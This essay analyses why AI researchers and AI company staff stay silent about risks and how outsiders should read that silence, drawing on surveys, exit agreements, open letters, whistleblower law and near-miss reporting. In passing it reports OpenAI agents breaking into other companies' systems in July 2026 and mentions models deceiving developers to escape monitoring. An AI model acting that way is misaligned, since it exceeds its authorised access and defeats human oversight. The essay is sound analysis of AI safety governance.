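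If AI companies were normalizing deviance, similar incidents would draw weaker responses each time. So far this has not clearly happened. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI stopped some training in July 2026 and paused training again in September, when it disclosed another incident. Two pauses are too few to establish a trend. The response to a tenth incident, after nine that did little harm, would be stronger evidence.

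### What AI researchers tell pollsters

Anonymous surveys remove some of the pressure to keep quiet, but three surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, most of them academics, and found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

A team at University College London asked thousands of researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%).

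The survey by Katja Grace that Yudkowsky cited in 2017 was the first in a series she now leads for the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 her team asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

| Survey | Usable replies | Share of those invited | What researchers answered | Result |
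|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 | About 10% | Whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | About 4% | What one thing worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% | How likely extinction or something similar is | Median of 5% |

The same person could give all three typical answers. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity could easily agree that her field should be concerned and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The London question resembles Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In both, an issue's low rank is little evidence of whether people are worried about it.

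The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted fears about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, or less if some answers fell into several categories. That is still a small minority, though slightly larger than the leading category, malicious use. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that existential risk drew a similar share of answers in universities and in industry.

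O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could foresee the future and hides how uncertain they are. Some people gave such high figures in response to the AI Impacts question that the mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

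Critics have also suspected that frightened researchers were more likely to reply, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some good reasons to doubt this. The invitation did not mention risk, the researchers were paid, and the median answer was also 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Still, people can write "5%" when they mean only that something is possible, so the median is better evidence that many researchers would not rule out a catastrophe than that its probability is 5%.

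The London survey is more exposed to this kind of bias. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the survey, but the analysis covers only about 4% of the 99,516 people emailed. The other 96% might be more or less worried than the people whose replies were analysed.

Survey results depend on how terms are defined as much as on who is sampled. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. But the definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

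All these surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable ("frontier") models. This is again a different question, because people can favour a slowdown because they worry about jobs or misuse, without expecting extinction.

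### Calm from examination or from unfamiliarity

Researchers' calm would be good evidence of safety if they had studied the arguments for danger and rejected them. Field therefore asked whether they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it less well were more likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks.

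Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. If so, part of the calm among AI researchers resembles that of the train passengers who have not investigated the smell. But the correlation between familiarity with safety research and calling the risks overstated is weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

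People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's experts (51%) agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The experts' views barely changed after he gave them short passages to read, some of which argued that AI was dangerous. This counts against the idea that sceptics are sceptical only because they haven't heard the case, though a few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind.

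Researchers can also misjudge one another. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, what they believed and what they thought others in the field believed. About 17% believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%. The question was about technical optimism, not danger, but researchers who read one another's papers and attend the same conferences still greatly overestimated how many colleagues held a confident view.

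### What keeps staff quiet

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreements also forbade signers to mention that the terms existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left that spring without signing. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

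Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed the company to do so. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. That July an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of his company's agreements with departing staff had also barred criticism, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

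A secret agreement of this kind misleads outsiders more than an open one. Suppose ten worried people leave a company, and each would have a 40% chance of speaking out if free to do so. All ten would stay quiet only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), so an outsider would take their silence as very strong evidence that they were not worried. If an agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 4%, all ten stay quiet 66% of the time and their silence means little. Outsiders can allow for this if they know about the agreement, but otherwise they will be wrongly reassured.

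In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They asked the companies to allow criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

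Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign openly. The anonymous signatures are evidence of fear, although four people are a tiny share of OpenAI's staff.

Staff have other reasons for silence that would remain even if exit agreements changed. Many own shares whose value could fall if the public thought the company's models were unsafe. An employee bound by confidentiality may be able to say that she is frightened but not what frightened her, which makes her easy to dismiss. Someone who thinks her company is more careful than its rivals may also stay silent out of loyalty, believing that embarrassing it would make the world less safe.

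An employee may also assume that a colleague would have spoken up if something were badly wrong. This coverage-supported inference depends on someone knowing enough to raise the alarm. In a company that keeps information secret between teams, one team may see a worrying test result while another knows that the relevant safeguard is weak. Each hears nothing from the other and assumes that the problem is under control.

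Speaking out alone may also seem useless, since the company can replace one researcher who resigns. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional pledge in response. Researchers would promise to walk out only once enough others at the leading companies had promised the same. In Granovetter's terms, this would let people with high thresholds commit without waiting for anyone to go first.

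### From thirteen names to more than a thousand

By the summer of 2026, speaking out had become much easier. That July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate.

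But the change in what staff will risk is smaller than it appears from the numbers. Signatories of the 2024 letter criticised their own employers. Signatories of the 2026 letter, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, instead asked for the government's help. An employee who signed the 2026 letter was agreeing with her bosses, so her signature is better evidence of what she thinks about coordination than of whether she would report a problem at work.

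Some staff have given stronger warnings under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, warned of extinction in September and added that the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for long (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

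These people hold senior posts or are well known in the field, so their employers would find it awkward to punish them. They show that a worried employee can now speak up and keep her job, but junior staff may not feel as safe.

### The reports of November 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

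OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited a recent delay in training. Neither company denied in its reply that staff were worried.

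Two dozen sources cannot show how common the worry is. If the companies had 5,000 technical staff between them, a reporter could find two dozen frightened people whether 50 or 4,000 of the staff were frightened. Frightened people also have more reason to contact a reporter than contented ones do. And the sources may not be independent, since several could be repeating what they heard in one meeting. Readers cannot check any of this because they don't know who the sources are.

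An employee who could lose her job for talking to a reporter takes a bigger risk than one who signs a letter her bosses have signed, and anonymity also lets her speak more frankly about them. The report also fits what Hubinger and Pachocki had said openly. It is therefore good evidence that serious worry exists inside both companies, though it provides little evidence of how many people share it.

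Outsiders may soon depend on such accounts even more. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to restrict more of the systems that are best at coding or AI research to internal use. If a company never releases its strongest model, independent experts will have fewer chances to find its faults. Gioino writes that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the public cannot completely trust the companies' own accounts of their models' safety.

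### Do staff frighten one another?

Staff may also be making one another more afraid than the evidence warrants. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) describes the people building frontier AI as a small group who think alike. She quotes Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expected AI to leave nearly everyone unemployable. Lin thought people should be angry with him, but said, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Lin was talking about jobs, not extinction, but people who seldom meet anyone outside their circle could come to exaggerate any danger.

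AI researchers could amplify one another's alarm or calm in good faith. Suppose two engineers each think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and each then notices a different warning sign that is twice as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Anyone who knew both signs should raise the estimate to 31%. But if each engineer hears that the other is worried, becomes more worried, and then treats the other's growing worry as fresh evidence, they could end up counting both signs twice and reach 64%. If the signs were equally strong but reassuring, the same mistake would put the risk at 0.7% instead of 2.7%.

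People also choose whom they spend time with. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. The audience was already far more alarmed than the field because worried people were more likely to come. Someone who met AI researchers mainly at such events would think a 50% estimate was ordinary.

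The burst of warnings in September could have come from worry that people had long hidden or from worry they had just picked up from one another, since either would come out quickly once somebody went first. Within two days of Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, Paul Christiano had also warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano's worry was not new, since he had published a 22% estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in 2023. Coxon also told the BBC that colleagues were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property, but he would have heard mostly from people willing to confide in him.

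If friends amplify one another's alarm, that cannot easily explain why researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5% as everybody else. It could explain why some insiders give figures several times higher. But staff also have access to unreleased models, and may be more frightened because they have seen more. Economists use the term "reflection problem" for this difficulty, in which an observer cannot tell from the similarity of a group's views alone whether its members influenced one another or reacted to the same facts.

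Researchers could separate the influence of a social circle from that of access to unreleased models by surveying people who share the circle but not the access. Suppose staff who work with these models put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average, and researchers elsewhere put it at 8%. If the staff's friends who have never seen the models also say about 20%, the social circle probably explains most of the gap. If the friends say about 9%, access to the models is the more likely cause, although staff may also have been more worried before they were hired. A company could check this by asking recruits for an estimate before they start and again six months later.

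The same survey could ask staff to guess how worried their colleagues are. The guesses should be too low if people are hiding their worry, and too high if a few frightened people dominate the conversation. An outside body would have to collect the answers, since employees who distrust their managers would not be candid on a company form.

To test whether the fear is justified, staff could privately forecast the results of each new model's safety tests before anyone runs them. Outsiders would have reason to give the most frightened employees' alarm more weight if those employees forecast more accurately than their calm colleagues, and less if they kept predicting failures that never came.

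## What makes warnings easier to give and silence easier to read?

A train passenger who smells burning could make the mistake of raising the alarm over hot brakes or of staying quiet about a fire. How sure she should be before she speaks depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let p be the probability of a fire, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed fire. Speaking up costs (1 − p) × F on average, and staying quiet costs p × M. Speaking up is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

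p > F / (F + M).

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for giving a warning is a 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, chance of danger. Someone who speaks up just above that threshold will be wrong almost 99 times in 100, but will still do less harm on average than if she had kept quiet.

The more disruptive an alarm is, the more likely the danger must be to justify it. Asking a colleague to repeat a safety test takes almost no effort, so a 1% chance of a catastrophe easily justifies it. If halting a whole industry would do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe must be at least about 9% to justify the halt.

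People often stay quiet above the threshold because they alone suffer for a false alarm but share the benefit of a true one. Suppose again that an unreported fire would do 4 units of harm to each of thirty passengers, and that a false alarm would do 1 unit of harm to the speaker, through embarrassment. She will speak when the chance of fire is above 20% (1/5) if she counts only the harm to herself, but above 0.8% (1/121) if she counts the harm to everyone. The others can infer much more from her silence in the second case, because it means she thinks a fire very unlikely.

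### Crying wolf

The rule so far leaves out what happens after a false alarm. If people stop listening, they may ignore a later warning about a real danger, and that loss should count as part of F. Tornado warnings are a good test because about three quarters of those in the United States are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The casualty data do not show whether people had ignored the warnings.

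Surveys of how people responded to warnings are less clear. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather. In counties where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken protective action were about 18% lower. Yet 65% of respondents thought false alarms were rare in their area, when in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between a county's false alarms and protective action in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The share of false alarms there averaged almost 90%, so the surveys may have covered too few counties with reliable warnings for comparison.

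An experiment avoids the problem that counties differ in other ways. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave 2,000 people in Britain 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons, showed them a forecast, and asked how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For one group, about 28% of the warnings in the first nine seasons were likely to be false, and for another about 57%. When a warning came in the tenth season, the first group offered an average of 330 points for protection and the second offered 305. Doubling the share of false alarms cut the response by only about 8%, though early false alarms reduced it as much as recent ones.

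A third group, which had experienced many missed alarms, had learned to find silence less reassuring. When this group received no warning in the last season, it offered 202 points, while the group with accurate forecasts offered 170.

When a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, fear of crying wolf is a poor reason to wait until danger is likely. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 99, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a real danger will arise while people still remember the false alarm. If the false alarm makes the next warning 8% less effective, it does about 0.8 units of further harm (0.1 × 99 × 0.08), and the probability of danger needed to justify an alarm rises from 1% to 1.8%. Even if the next warning were 30% less effective, that threshold would be only about 4%.

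How people interpret false alarms seems to matter more than how many they have had. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Those who thought warnings were often false were less likely to evacuate, but their impressions were not significantly related to the actual record of false alarms. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally do not reduce response when people understand the basis for the warning.

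One way to explain that basis is to give a probability. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference, but adding the chance of freezing to the forecast improved both people's decisions and their willingness to follow advice. An engineer who says there is a 3% chance of serious harm is not proved wrong if no harm occurs. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly argues for presenting volcanic alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, rather than as predictions of an eruption.

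### When embarrassment is useful

Grace thinks the fear of looking foolish probably makes people too calm overall, but she raises the possibility that it sometimes restrains people who would panic needlessly if they were alone. The smoke experiments cannot rule this out, because the researchers counted only failures to react.

Whether making alarms easier to raise helps therefore depends on which alarms people were holding back. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an informed employee has a 20% chance of raising the alarm if it is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is harmless. The table shows what happens when she becomes twice as likely to speak up about a real danger. The lower the likelihood ratio, the more reassuring her silence is.

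| | Alarm if dangerous | Alarm if harmless | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 10% | 0.89 | 18% |
| She had held back mostly real alarms | 40% | 12% | 0.68 | 27% |
| She had held back both kinds equally | 40% | 20% | 0.75 | 18% |
| She had held back mostly needless alarms | 40% | 30% | 0.86 | 13% |

In the last case, silence is hardly more informative than before, and somebody has to investigate three times as many false alarms. A good remedy makes speaking up easier specifically for people who have evidence.

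### Publishing what people privately think

If people stay quiet because they wrongly believe that nobody agrees with them, the simplest remedy is to tell them how many people do. The best evidence that this can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) anonymously surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 from the same area. Of these men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed.

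The researchers told half of the men the true number, then offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who learned the number, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives found work.

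The men could have been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment, which conceals each person's answer, in a national survey. The experiment put support at 80%, almost the same as the 82% who expressed it directly. But people can support a woman's right to work without thinking that it is good for her family. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found the same underestimate among students at King Saud University, but markedly different patterns when the questions were about effects on the family. A published figure can therefore mislead people about how much their neighbours agree with them.

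Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, tested whether learning what others think about climate change makes people more willing to discuss it. They asked 194 American students in classrooms for their views, then showed them a fake graph indicating either that most of the class was concerned or that most was not. They then told the students that they would have to discuss climate change in small groups. Concerned students were more willing to take part if they thought the others were concerned too, mainly because they expected to seem more competent. Whether they expected the others to like them made no difference. Every student saw one graph or the other, so the experiment compared encouragement with discouragement. That difference is probably larger than the effect of correcting a mistaken belief about what others think.

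With real figures, the effect is much smaller. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested the remedy in 11 countries and found that publishing the true level of agreement had almost no effect. Willingness to express an opinion rose by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, an increase that could have been due to chance. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* found that a similar message slightly raised support for climate policy in countries with looser social norms, but not in countries with stricter ones.

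The Saudi men may have responded more strongly because they learned about neighbours who would notice whether their wives worked. Geiger and Swim likewise found that students' willingness to talk was related to what they thought other students believed, but not to what they thought the American public believed. The Americans who became more supportive of a climate treaty after learning what the Chinese public thought also had a practical reason to care about that group. An engineer at an AI company would probably find a survey of her own department more useful than a national poll.

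Publishing opinions can also silence people. In Geiger and Swim's experiment, students who doubted climate change became less willing to talk about it when they thought the class was concerned. If a company announced that 90% of its staff considered a model safe, the other 10% might say even less, although they could be the ones who had tested it. Outsiders could then infer less from their silence. The company could reduce this risk by separately publishing the answers of staff who had tested the model, so that outsiders wouldn't have to guess their views.

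Another way to bring out private views, Grace suggests, is to let people talk in pairs or small groups before they meet in a large one. Raising a worry with one colleague is not very embarrassing, and two worried people can more easily speak up together. If staff also write down their estimates before any discussion, they cannot copy one another, so ten calm people are stronger evidence of safety than one.

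### Reporting near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before sharing information from them. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, unless the event was a crime or an accident. Pilots,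 controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports. Flying has become far safer over the same period, but better instruments and training also contributed, so nobody can say how many lives the reports saved.

Reporting near misses makes silence more informative because near misses are much more common than disasters. Suppose a dangerous AI system would cause ten near misses a year and a safe one would cause two. If staff report 5% of them, the dangerous system has a 60% chance of going a year without a report and the safe one has a 90% chance, so the likelihood ratio of silence (dangerous to safe) is about 0.66. If staff report half, the chances are 0.1% and 25%, and the ratio is about 0.004. At that rate, even the safe system would usually lead to at least one report, so a manager who receives none should also check whether staff trust the reporting system.

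Current reporting rules for AI companies cover few near misses. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-ins under this law.

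The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty began in August 2025, and the act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce it a year later. The act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious damage to property. Under either law, a year without reports would mainly show that no AI system had caused serious harm, and regulators would learn little about how close one had come.

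Experience in aviation suggests that staff at AI companies would report more near misses if they could send the reports to a body that neither employs nor punishes them. However, there are only a few leading AI companies, so an expert could often recognise which one a report came from even with names removed. A company might also fear that competitors would learn from the reports how its systems work.

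### Protecting people who speak out

An employee who warns the public may lose her job even if she is right. Suppose she values preventing a disaster at 100 units and expects to lose 50 in pay and future work if she speaks. She will stay quiet unless she thinks the disaster is more than 50% likely. If the law cut her expected loss to 5 units, she would speak at anything above 5%. People who knew this could then infer from her silence that she put the risk at 5% or less, whereas before they could infer only that she put it at 50% or less.

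Ordinary whistleblower law does little for AI staff because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks AI staff fear are legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, add that retaliation is very hard to prove. They describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but other employees may still decide that objecting is dangerous.

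Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that the law can encourage people to give warnings. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied more than 200 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and about 14% of those in other industries. But that difference reflects rewards more than protection. Fraud also leaves documents that an investigator can check, while a forecast that a future model will be dangerous has no such record behind it.

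California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within their company. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may therefore have no protection under this law, and the same may be true of someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

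From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act. That protection can cover contractors and former staff as well as employees, but it may not cover people who report a danger that breaks no rule.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would protect more people. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if it broke no law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and Senate negotiators were debating whether to make companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen,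 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported more willingness to regulate but warned that regulation might not come quickly.

Federal legislation could also reduce protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a law covered SB 53 without replacing its safeguards, staff in California would lose them.

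Even a strong law makes only some silences easier to read. If employees can safely report to officials but not to the press, officials can draw conclusions from a lack of reports. The public can do so only if it knows that officials would announce a serious report.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

People can also decide what will count as an alarm before a possible danger appears. Grace observes that a dean who requires students to leave a dormitory whenever the alarm rings does not feel awkward each time it rings. The students can leave without seeming frightened, because they are following a rule. She proposes that AI companies could similarly appoint a fire warden with the authority to stop a project.

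Leading AI companies have adopted a version of this idea. Their safety frameworks name dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and specify stronger safeguards for models that have them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had such an ability, so nobody had to argue that the model was definitely dangerous. This is one favourable example, and the company still released the model.

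A fixed threshold makes the absence of an alarm informative only if outsiders know that someone ran the test and would have acted on a bad result. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the developer always announces a flag, silence is 0.22 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one (0.2/0.9). If it waives half the flags without telling anyone, the ratio rises to 0.63 (0.6/0.95), and outsiders who still assume 0.22 will be much too reassured.

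AI companies write their own safety thresholds, so they can waive or change them, and they have a reason to do so when a test result threatens an important launch. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's SB 53 makes quiet changes harder by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them and explain material changes, but it mostly lets developers choose their own thresholds.

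A threshold also works only for dangers that somebody anticipated. A test for help with biological weapons may provide no evidence about whether an agent will break into another company's computers. Staff who notice an unexpected danger still have to raise the alarm themselves, without a rule to cite.
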